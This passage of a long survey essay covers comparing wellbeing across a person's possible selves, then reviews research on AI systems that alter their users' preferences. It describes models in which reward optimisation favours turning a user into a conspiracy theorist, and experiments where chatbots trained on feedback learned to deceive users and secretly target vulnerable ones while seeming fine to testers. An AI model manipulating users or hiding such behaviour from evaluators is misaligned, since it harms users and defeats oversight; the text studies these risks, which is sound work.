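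The last condition rules out the Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each ranking. Suppose a younger self ranks three careers in the order police, library, acting, and an older self ranks them library, acting, police. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, the library gets 5 points and the police 4. If the younger self instead ranks them police, acting, library, and the older self library, police, acting, the police get 5 points and the library 4. The result reverses even though only acting has moved and neither self has changed its preference between the police and the library.

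Pettigrew finds this condition implausible and defends the Borda count against the common complaint that voters can manipulate it by misreporting their preferences. The selves could not do this, because we would be counting their real preferences. But if we remove acting from the list, the other two careers tie at 3 points each, and how well life as a librarian would go for someone should not depend on whether acting is on the list.

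Numerical preference strengths don't solve the problem unless we can compare them between selves. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when each person has a numerical scale that can't be compared with anyone else's. Pettigrew's average avoids the theorem by assuming a common scale. The present-aim theory makes the present self a dictator, and the Pareto criterion leaves many options unranked. Diagonalism violates the first condition because it can rank single life above marriage when both selves prefer marriage.

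### Putting two selves on one scale

Bricker admits that precise utilities are an idealisation, but argues that comparing a person's possible selves requires no more serious an assumption than comparing that person at different ages, because people can vary as much within one life as between two possible lives.

The taxi driver in New York and the philosopher in Wyoming are two possible futures of the same young graduate. If we can compare each one's satisfaction with the graduate's, we can also compare the two with each other. But we have weaker evidence for comparing the two, because nobody remembers both lives.

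Pettigrew considers several ways to construct the common scale. One, suggested by Harsanyi, is to ask someone to imagine being each of two people, and then to rank being the first person in one situation against being the second in another. Pettigrew doubts that he could empathise well enough with the parent he might become to make such a ranking.

A simpler rule assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. In Nagel's grid, this produces a tie on both methods, because each self gives 1 to its favourite period and 0 to the other. Pettigrew objects that the rule also lets people improve their lives by imagining horrors. If a man thinks of a new worst outcome, it takes the value 0 and raises the value of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream.

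Another approach is to look for two outcomes that the person values as much after the change as before. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation, might say that she will like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as ever. But a full description of an outcome includes her job, and she will value both jobs differently. Perhaps the *difference* in how much she values the two flavours will stay the same, which would fix the unit of the scale but not its zero.

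Pettigrew therefore proposes *matching intervals*, in which the person compares a change in how much they value one outcome with the difference in value between two outcomes. Suppose Aneri used to value police work at 3 with dull colleagues and 5 with good ones. After joining the police, she judges that the value she gives police work with good colleagues has risen by that difference, to 7. She also used to value conservation at 6 with dull colleagues and 8 with good ones, and she judges that the value she gives conservation with dull colleagues has fallen by the difference between those values, to 4.

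These two judgments fix both the unit and the zero. If the gambling method gave her new self provisional values of 8 and 2 for the same two outcomes, we would halve each of that self's provisional values and add 3.

This is less demanding than judging the absolute strength of a desire, but it still relies on Aneri remembering how she used to feel. Before she joins, she can only guess what her later judgment will be.

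### Whether patients keep the same standards

Health researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. As patients live with an illness, their answers to the same question may change in meaning. Researchers call this *response shift* and usually distinguish three kinds. In recalibration, someone who has got used to exhaustion now calls it "moderate", though they once called the same level "severe". In reprioritisation, they come to care more about, say, family and less about work. In reconceptualisation, they change their idea of what a good quality of life includes.

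Only recalibration is purely a change in the measuring scale. Reprioritisation is a change in preferences, so a researcher who corrected for it would remove what a preference theory has to explain.

The usual way to detect recalibration is the *then-test*, in which patients rate their earlier condition again after treatment. In *How peoples’ ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?*, 98 patients scored 36.4 on average for problems with their mouths before treatment and 12.7 afterwards, an improvement of 23.7. Looking back, they rated their earlier condition at 32.4 on average, which reduces the improvement to 19.7. The average shift of 4 varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 15.3.

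*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. Of these, 130 found some response shift, but only 793 of the 4,868 effects tested (16%) showed it. The difference is unsurprising, since a study that tests many effects is likely to find a shift in at least one. The median shift in then-tests was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small and similar to the dental result.

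Errors of memory can look like recalibration on the then-test. In *Item response theory and factor analysis as a mean to characterize occurrence*, a study of 381 breast cancer patients, recalibration was statistically significant on 11 of 22 aspects of quality of life six months after surgery. Patients with a high quality of life tended to remember it as slightly worse than they had reported, while patients with a low quality of life tended to remember it as slightly better. Random errors in the first answers would produce the same pattern.

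Interviews provide some independent evidence of recalibration. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview research, reports signs of it in ten of 14 studies. Some patients compared themselves with people in worse health, and some lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. But someone who expects less may really be less disappointed, as well as more generous with their ratings. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much of the gap between dialysis patients' ratings and other people's predictions arises because the two groups use the scale differently.

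### Remembered and recorded satisfaction

Prati and Senik's *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020) uses a British survey in which the same people rated their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 7 every year and said whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. In nearly 112,000 answers from about 20,000 people, the change people reported matched the change in their ratings less than half the time. In about 17% of answers, people reported an improvement that didn't appear in their ratings, and in about 8% they reported a decline that didn't appear. Among people who rated their lives at 6, the figures were 23% and 3%.

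Prati and Senik treated these mismatches mainly as errors of memory, but stricter standards could also explain many of them. If your standards have risen, you may give your life the same 6 as last year and be right that it has improved. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) used memories in British data to estimate changes in how people use the scale. It found that events usually affect satisfaction and scale use in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood have particularly strong effects on scale use. If losing a job lowers people's standards as well as their satisfaction, their ratings will understate the harm.

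Other evidence suggests that people's standards are fairly stable over longer periods. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a forum discussion, describes a German survey in which people chose which of nine pictures best showed how their satisfaction had changed over time. The patterns they remembered closely matched their past ratings. This is some evidence against a large drift in the scale. But a picture of a rising line doesn't show how far satisfaction rose, so a moderate change in the unit could go unnoticed.

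### Correcting happiness surveys

In a more recent paper, Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, explored what follows if people's standards do change. They write the rating someone gives as:

rating = (actual satisfaction − k) ÷ d

Here k moves the zero point of the scale and d changes its unit. Someone whose actual satisfaction is 8 will answer about 7.3 if d rises from 1 to 1.1, or 6 if k rises from 0 to 2. To estimate these changes, Prati and Senik compared people's past ratings with how they now rate the same period. They allowed for a memory error of 0.12 points, which they measured by asking Americans to recall how satisfied they had been two weeks earlier.

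The correction makes a large difference. Between 1959 and 2008, Americans' average rating rose only from about 6.6 to 7.3 out of 10, with no clear trend after allowing for changes in the surveys. Yet in each survey people said they had been less satisfied five years before, by 0.74 points on average. Suppose changing standards explain this discrepancy. Then actual satisfaction roughly doubled if only the zero of people's scale moved, and rose about two and a half times if only the unit changed. In Ukraine, average ratings were the same in 2023 as in 2018, but corrected satisfaction fell by about two points.

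In a German survey from the 1980s, having a child lowered reported satisfaction by 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, having a child raised satisfaction by 0.20 points assuming the scale's unit had changed, or by a statistically insignificant 0.05 points assuming its zero had moved.

But satisfied people tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved, as Prati and Senik found in 2020. New parents who are glad of their child may therefore remember the previous year as worse than it was, and the correction would wrongly treat this as evidence of a stricter scale. Prati and Senik acknowledge that the childbirth effect shrinks, and may become negative, if they assume a larger memory error.

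Prati and Senik also asked 1,627 Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed in the past five years. It had risen for 42% and fallen for 20%, and the rest saw no change. This suggests that standards do change, but people whose standards rose may have become harder to please, rather than just giving the same satisfaction a lower score. The researchers concede that they can't distinguish these explanations with their data, and think both probably play a part.

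Behaviour might help to distinguish a real change in satisfaction from a change in how people use the scale. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* argues that if the scale has stretched, the link between people's ratings and their big life decisions should weaken. Someone who answers 3 today would be less unhappy than someone who gave the same answer decades ago, and so would have less reason to change their life. The link could also weaken for other reasons, such as a change in how difficult or expensive those decisions are.

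### What remains if comparisons are only rough

If we couldn't compare satisfaction between selves, we would have to rely on one self's preferences or on what all the selves accept, and the second often gives no answer. If the selves shared only a zero point between liking and disliking a life, diagonalism could still settle the marriage case, because the married self dislikes their life and the single self likes theirs. Bricker's Analysis 2 could still reject the slave pill for the same reason. But neither could choose between two careers that you would like. An average would give a verdict only when every self in one life favoured it and no self in the other did.

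Knowing roughly how the two selves' units compare would help much more. Suppose the selves share a zero, and we know that one point on the older self's scale is worth between half a point and two points on the younger self's. In Nagel's grid, the older self's 2 is then worth between 1 and 4 on the younger self's scale, so diagonalism ranks youth at least as high as old age. The average favours youth throughout this range, since each of the older self's points would have to be worth more than three of the younger self's to reverse it. The verdict is even more secure for the would-be parent who would value a childless life at 120 and parenthood at only 12, because the comparison would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change it.

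Closer choices are much more sensitive to the scale. In the parenthood example, if the present self has a weight of 0.3, parenthood scores 9.6 and the childless life 8.6. If the future parent's 12 should be 10.5, parenthood falls to 8.55 and the childless life scores higher. Surveys can't yet rule out an error of that size, since the estimated effect of childbirth on satisfaction can be positive or negative depending on how Prati and Senik correct the scale.

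## Objectives for an AI system that can change its user's preferences

Someone choosing between two careers can be vague about how much their later satisfaction should count. An engineer training an AI system to satisfy its users has to be more exact, because training requires a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to whatever the system does. Engineers often base this rule on what users say or click, and they usually assume that each user's preferences stay the same. But a chatbot or a recommender system (software that picks what someone sees next) can change what its user wants, and it may score higher by doing so than by serving the user well.

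*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models this problem and compares eight objectives that such a system could have. Several closely match theories of wellbeing from earlier sections.

### A reward function that the system can alter

In the standard model, a system in situation s takes an action a, gets a score R(s, a) and moves to a new situation. The goal of training is to find a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that maximizes the total score over a fixed number of steps, called the planning horizon.

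Carroll and colleagues add the user's *cognitive state*, written θ. It includes everything about the user that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. R(θ, s, a) is the score that a user in cognitive state θ would give action a in situation s. Each action affects the next θ as well as the next s. An action therefore has one score for each cognitive state the user could be in, and the model does not specify which score to use.

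One could instead treat θ as part of the situation and keep a single fixed reward function, much as Stigler and Becker did in economics when they redescribed changes of taste as changes in accumulated capital. Carroll and colleagues reply that the engineer still has to choose an objective. Scoring each action by the user's cognitive state at that moment is already such a choice, and otherwise the engineer has to say how θ affects the score. They also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, so the hard part is choosing the objective.

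### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he stays as he is now, or goes back to it. His two possible selves score the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he is now** | 10 | −100 |
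| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose we score each action by the preferences Bob has when the system takes it. The first push towards conspiracy theories scores −100, and every later one scores 100. Over two steps, the system gets 20 by doing nothing and −100 + 100 = 0 by pushing both times. Over three steps, it gets 30 by doing nothing and 100 by pushing every time. So if the system plans over more than two steps, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

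A stronger initial objection would only delay this. If the first push scored −1,000, pushing would still score higher overall once the horizon reached thirteen steps. One could reply that if Bob really objects to being changed, his objection should grow with the horizon. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and as Carroll and colleagues point out, neither self would ever have a reason to stop.

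They prove a theorem about long horizons for simple cases in which the user has two possible cognitive states, the system can irreversibly move them from one to the other, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose that after the change the system can earn a higher average score per step than it ever could without it, with each step scored by the user's preferences at the time. Then if the horizon is long enough, every best policy changes the user, because making the change loses a fixed amount of score while the gain grows with each further step. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers if the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic in his case is similar.

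The theorem's condition depends on comparing satisfaction between two selves. If 100 on the conspiracy theorist's scale were worth only 10 on present Bob's scale, each later push would score no higher than doing nothing, and the system would never make up for the first push. Someone who defends scoring each moment by that moment's preferences could therefore argue that the change is good for Bob if the numbers are comparable.

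Carroll and colleagues answer with a case in which both selves prefer that the system do nothing. The present self scores doing nothing at 5 and a push at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, the system gets 15 by doing nothing and 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by pushing twice and then stopping. The highest-scoring policy therefore includes pushes that neither self wants.

This is like Bykvist's cases against Dominance, in which a person is better off in a life that both of their possible selves rank lower. He could say that the changed self is better off here too. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a system is permitted to change someone who would refuse the change under either set of preferences.

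### Eight objectives

Another example adapts Parfit's case of the would-be poet, who simply lost interest in poetry. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he will come to hate the life. This table shows the best policy for Bob and for Derek under each objective, assuming that Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist and that the horizon is longer than two steps:

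| Objective | How it scores the system | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time** | Each action by the user's preferences at that moment | Change him | Do nothing |
| **Final** | Every action by the preferences the user ends up with | Change him | Encourage him until the last step |
| **Initial** | Every action by the preferences the user started with | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| **Natural-shift** | Each action by the preferences the user would have had by then without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him |
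| **Constrained** | As for real-time, but the system must not alter how the user's preferences develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| **Short-sighted** | Only the next action, by the user's present preferences | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| **Privileged** | Every action by one chosen set of preferences | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| **Unanimous improvement** | Each policy by whether every possible self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

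**Real-time reward** is attractive because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. It is essentially the "true utility" that Loewenstein and colleagues used to measure the cost of bad forecasts. It also adds up each period's value to the person living it, the same values that diagonalism compares. But Bykvist need not approve of changing Bob, because he assumes that a person's attitudes are autonomous and thinks that satisfying attitudes to other times can make a life as a whole better.

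**Final reward** assumes that people judge best in retrospect, as does the view that later preferences decide. The system can exploit this by changing the user's preferences so that they end up approving. Even with a horizon of one step, a push scores 100 by the preferences Bob ends up with, while doing nothing scores 10. For Derek, the highest-scoring policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. Presumably his old ambition then returns, and he approves in retrospect of a life he hated while living it.

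**Initial reward** seems to remove the incentive to manipulate the user, since the user's later preferences don't affect the score. But it can lock people into the preferences they start with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers record his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he recovers. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because by then he may still ask for conspiracy theories.

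Derek's case shows that a system maximizing initial reward can also change people. Derek is ambitious at first and wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one and keeps him at it, even though he then scores each step at −10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to Parfit's present-aim theory, but under that theory Derek could stop as soon as he wanted to. The match is closer if the system replans at every step from the user's current preferences. It would then stop encouraging Derek once he hated poetry, though it would still have got him started.

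**Natural-shift reward** avoids some of this lock-in by accounting for preference changes that would have happened anyway. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would recover by the second step if left alone, this objective favours stopping after the first step. It works badly for Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the system, because it still evaluates his life by that ambition after he has lost it. It also does not reward a therapy chatbot for helping someone towards preferences they would not have reached alone.

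**Constrained reward** goes further and forbids influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it changes how likely their preferences are to develop in different ways, compared with a system that does nothing. This protects Bob and Derek, but in many settings it lets the system do little. It would also rule out a tutor who gets a child interested in chemistry.

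**Short-sighted reward** counts only the result of the next action, which is meant to stop the system from planning to change anyone. But an action that influences the user can still earn a high immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a better response than ordinary news at first, but then makes users distrust the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait for a trusting user, while one with a longer horizon can account for the later distrust. A short-sighted system could also lead someone along one of von Weizsäcker's improvement sequences, such as one more glass of wine at a time, because it satisfies the person's current tastes and ignores how those tastes will change.

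No planning horizon is safe in general. A longer one may discourage clickbait but give the system time to make people addicted. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender can end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead, even if it picks each video by how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session. This happens if engineers keep retraining the recommender on the results and its predictions become accurate enough.

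**Privileged reward** scores everything by a single set of preferences that somebody has chosen as the right one. These could be Harsanyi's true preferences, or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. This works well if the choice is a good one, but people may never reach such an ideal state of mind, so engineers can't ask someone in it what they want. Privileging a set of preferences also doesn't guarantee that the user will keep them. If the engineers privilege Derek's ambition, the system will make him a poet and he will lose that ambition.

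**Unanimous improvement** is close to the intrapersonal Pareto criterion, with doing nothing as the point of comparison. A policy qualifies if every self the user could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the system must choose one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst but disagree about which career is better, so the system may encourage either one.

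In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that qualifies, because his present self objects to every push. Unanimity can be even more restrictive, because it lets selves who may never exist veto an improvement. Suppose an AI tutor could turn a pupil against learning altogether. A pupil changed in this way would rate every lesson as worse than no lesson, so unanimity forbids the tutor to teach, even though nobody intends to change the pupil like this. Bricker, by contrast, refused to let a person's unrealised selves help judge their life.

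Bricker's and Pettigrew's theories average over the user's selves, which none of the eight objectives does. Over three steps, present Bob would score a life with three pushes at −300, and Bob as a conspiracy theorist would score it at 300. He is a conspiracy theorist for two of the three steps, so Bricker's average is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, and it also favours changing him. Pettigrew's average favours doing nothing if present Bob has a weight above 0.45. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory is real progress, but ask how anyone would set the weights and whether resetting them at each decision would lead to inconsistent plans.

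### How closely common training methods match

Carroll and colleagues argue that engineers already use several of these objectives without meaning to. Some recommender systems learn to maximise clicks or other engagement over many steps. Each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment, so this objective resembles real-time reward. If engineers instead learn a user's preferences first and then train a system to satisfy them over a long interaction, the objective is closer to initial reward.

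Chatbots are harder to classify. Engineers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished replies and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. If each fragment of text counts as a step, this resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading all of it. That could help explain why chatbots flatter people. But if a whole reply counts as one step, the same training resembles a short-sighted objective. Carroll and colleagues list it under both objectives.

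These matches rest on strong assumptions:

- The information available to the system reveals the user's cognitive state.
- People in the same state react to the system's actions in the same way.
- Training covers all the situations and states of mind in which users may start.

The people who compare replies are also often not the system's users. In that case, the training rewards the system for influencing the evaluators, and it is less clear what this implies for users. The match with final reward also requires the evaluators to begin each comparison in the same frame of mind.

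If these assumptions fail, the system learns from a mix of different people in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect this to work like privileged reward with an arbitrary standard, which could still favour changing people. That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which changes to expect. The matches are best read as explanations of how training could reward influence, and we would need measurements to know whether deployed systems change their users in these ways.

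### When the same numbers describe a good change

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and doing nothing at −100.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of changing Bob. An objective that uses only the scores and how the states change cannot distinguish the two cases. Real-time reward favours changing both people, and unanimous improvement favours leaving both alone.

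The numbers may leave out relevant facts, such as whether Diana has always wanted to be fit. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that engineers could include everything that matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines changes in people's moral judgments when they give feedback to AI systems. It reaches the related conclusion that designers need to know what caused these changes to decide which ones a system should follow, because some reflect better-formed preferences and others are closer to random variation.

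### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but think that requiring unanimity nearly always means doing nothing. They say that inaction always satisfies the objective. That isn't quite right, since in Taylor's case every self would prefer either career to inaction, so the objective rules out doing nothing. But they are right that the selves will often not agree in this way.

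They would have the system improve its best estimate of the user's wellbeing within several limits:

- It should not create too much conflict between the user's immediate wants and their deeper commitments.
- The user should still endorse what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end.
- The user's preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
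- The system should not make the user's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on false beliefs can distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy theories usually make someone's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not. Carroll and colleagues had combined beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state, so separating them is an improvement. But this limit would not prevent a change that involves no false beliefs, such as the one Bricker's complacency pill produces. Requiring later endorsement wouldn't help either, since the conspiracy theorist and the man who took the pill both approve of what happened to them.

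The limit on how far preferences may move is supposed to fill this gap, but its formula has odd results because it adds up the distance from the baseline at every step. If 0 means no difference and 1 a complete change, a shift of 0.1 that lasts a hundred steps counts as much as a shift of 1 that lasts ten. A small but permanent improvement in preferences from education could therefore reach the limit on its own.

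The formula also compares only average preferences. Suppose we represent someone's politics as a position on a line, and a system is equally likely to push them to either extreme. Their average position stays the same, so by this formula the system has no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition avoids this by comparing the probabilities of all the ways a person's preferences might develop.

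Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure distance, how large each limit should be, or which baseline to use. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Choosing a different baseline means deciding which preferences the person ought to have developed, and an engineer choosing a privileged set faces the same question.

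### Manipulation as an externality

An externality is an effect on other people that market prices don't reflect, such as pollution. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) extends the idea to advanced AI systems that alter people's preferences. It starts from the second welfare theorem, which holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade. An outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

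Suppose a government works out prices and payments that would lead a woman to buy piano lessons, which she prefers to everything else she can afford. After she gets the money but before she spends it, an AI shopping assistant makes her prefer a new phone. She buys the phone, so the market does not produce the outcome the government planned.

Formally, a function Φ maps a person's history to their preferences. A *manipulation externality* maps another agent's possible actions to changes in Φ. It undermines the plan if one of these actions makes the person prefer something else they can afford to what the plan gives them, and nobody has anticipated, priced or compensated for the change, or regulated it through people's rights. Perrier treats a change as benign if it comes from the person's own learning or from public information, or if it doesn't make them prefer something else they can afford.

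This definition works for Perrier's purpose of finding out when markets will carry out a plan. It is less suitable for judging wellbeing, because it depends on whether the person would now choose something else. If an AI system secretly made the woman love the piano lessons she was already going to buy, the change would count as benign under this definition. So would a change that made everyone content with whatever the plan gave them, however little.

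## Measured effects of AI systems on their users' preferences

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every evening for a month and then wants to continue. She may have learnt that it gives better advice than she expected, so her beliefs have changed but her aims haven't. She may open it out of habit. Or she may have come to want its company for its own sake. Only the last is a change of preference in the sense that matters for theories of wellbeing. It is also the hardest to measure, because all three can produce the same behaviour and often the same survey answers.

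### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

The most informative trial so far is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made a language model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and gradually disclosed more about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

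At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points, partly because people came to like the cold versions more. Measures of wanting moved the other way. As the month went on, people felt sadder when conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Among a separate group who had only one conversation, the version made no reliable difference a month later.

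The sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. The answers about future companionship are better evidence of a changed preference. Usefulness doesn't easily explain those answers, since participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. But they felt better understood by the warm versions, and using them made people more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. Some may want an AI companion only because they think it understands them. The trial measured beliefs and wants separately, but it didn't test whether participants would still want an AI companion if their beliefs changed.

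In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more develops this pattern. Continued access became more valuable to these people if wellbeing depends on satisfying wants, but less valuable if it depends on enjoyment. Their case is a milder version of Parfit's example of an addict whose drug creates a strong desire for the next dose but gives no pleasure. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health over a month.

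In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only people who had chosen AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

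Learning could explain much of this. At the start, participants expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental, and those expectations predicted their choices. Someone who expected little from an AI and found it fairly good has a reason to choose it again. Their underlying desire, perhaps to be heard without being judged, may not have changed. Researchers could test this by first showing people what each kind of support is like, then checking whether a month of conversations still changed their choices.

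The same doubt applies to *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions, whether or not it was personalised. They also found it increasingly useful, so they may have felt closer partly because they were learning what it could do.

### Beliefs and moral judgments

Some researchers have tried to change people's values on purpose. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were on a 9-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the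 average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for acts in a control condition, where a different chatbot avoided moral topics.

The persuasive chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Some of this shift might have happened anyway, because unusually high or low answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this out. But the control ratings are a weak check, because they averaged close to the middle of the scale from the start. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been a better check. Even if the whole effect is real, the experiment detects changes in moral judgment, which can happen without a change in preferences, as when someone judges nepotism less harshly but doesn't want more of it.

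In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for users who might be forming false beliefs, making value judgments that were not authentically their own, or acting against their values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two severe risks were rarer.

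The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had confirmed. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments.

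That last result is very weak evidence that such cases don't occur. The method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and people whose values have really changed may see nothing to regret. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't compare a user's values in June and December. Even if they could, they would have needed a reason to treat the June values as the authentic ones.

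### What training on approval rewards

Users' ratings are not a reliable safeguard either. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, and to those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, probably because regret was often among the signs of these cases. Training a system on such ratings would therefore reward it for influence that users don't notice, while penalising it for influence they come to regret.

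In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings after trying and enjoying it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the user more likely to try it. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic.

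Researchers simulated a therapy setting in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from clues in their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested it on typical users could easily miss the problem. Using another AI to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

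These experiments involved no real people, so they can't show that a chatbot changes them. They do show that training can teach a system to influence users when influence raises its score, as the formal models in the previous section predict. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a reason to distrust early ratings from real people. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the end of the month, so a developer who relied on the first ratings would have overestimated the later difference.

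### Experiments on recommender feeds

Recommender platforms can run much larger experiments, but they mostly record what people do. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers divided Netflix users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more recommendations for one category, such as films or unscripted shows. This design can measure how recommendations affect what people watch at the time, but not whether someone who watched more films came to like films more.

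*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote a social good led to a persistent rise in engagement. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned new patterns from users' behaviour during the campaign and kept showing them different content afterwards. The lasting change may therefore have been in the recommender rather than in the users, so behaviour that persists after an experiment is not enough to show a change of taste. To isolate a change in the users, experimenters would have to give everybody the same feed once the campaign was over.

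This problem also affects the debate about whether recommenders narrow people's tastes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the experimental findings as conflicting, though some studies found that people's listening became less varied over time. If a music service offers less variety, people may listen to less varied music even if what they would enjoy hasn't changed.

### Why engagement misreads a user with conflicting selves

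Engagement can mislead a platform even if its users' tastes never change and it only wants to make them happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user who has an impulsive self and a reflective self. They compare this user to a party guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping the host will take the bowl away.

While the reflective self is still interested, each item in the feed is worth *v* to it on average, compared with *W* for whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it remains interested with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may still go on to another item, each time with probability *p*. The expected number of items viewed, *T*, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, *S*, are:

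T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self avoids the platform altogether. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and compare three feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Holds the reflective self's interest longer** | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **More compulsive** | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

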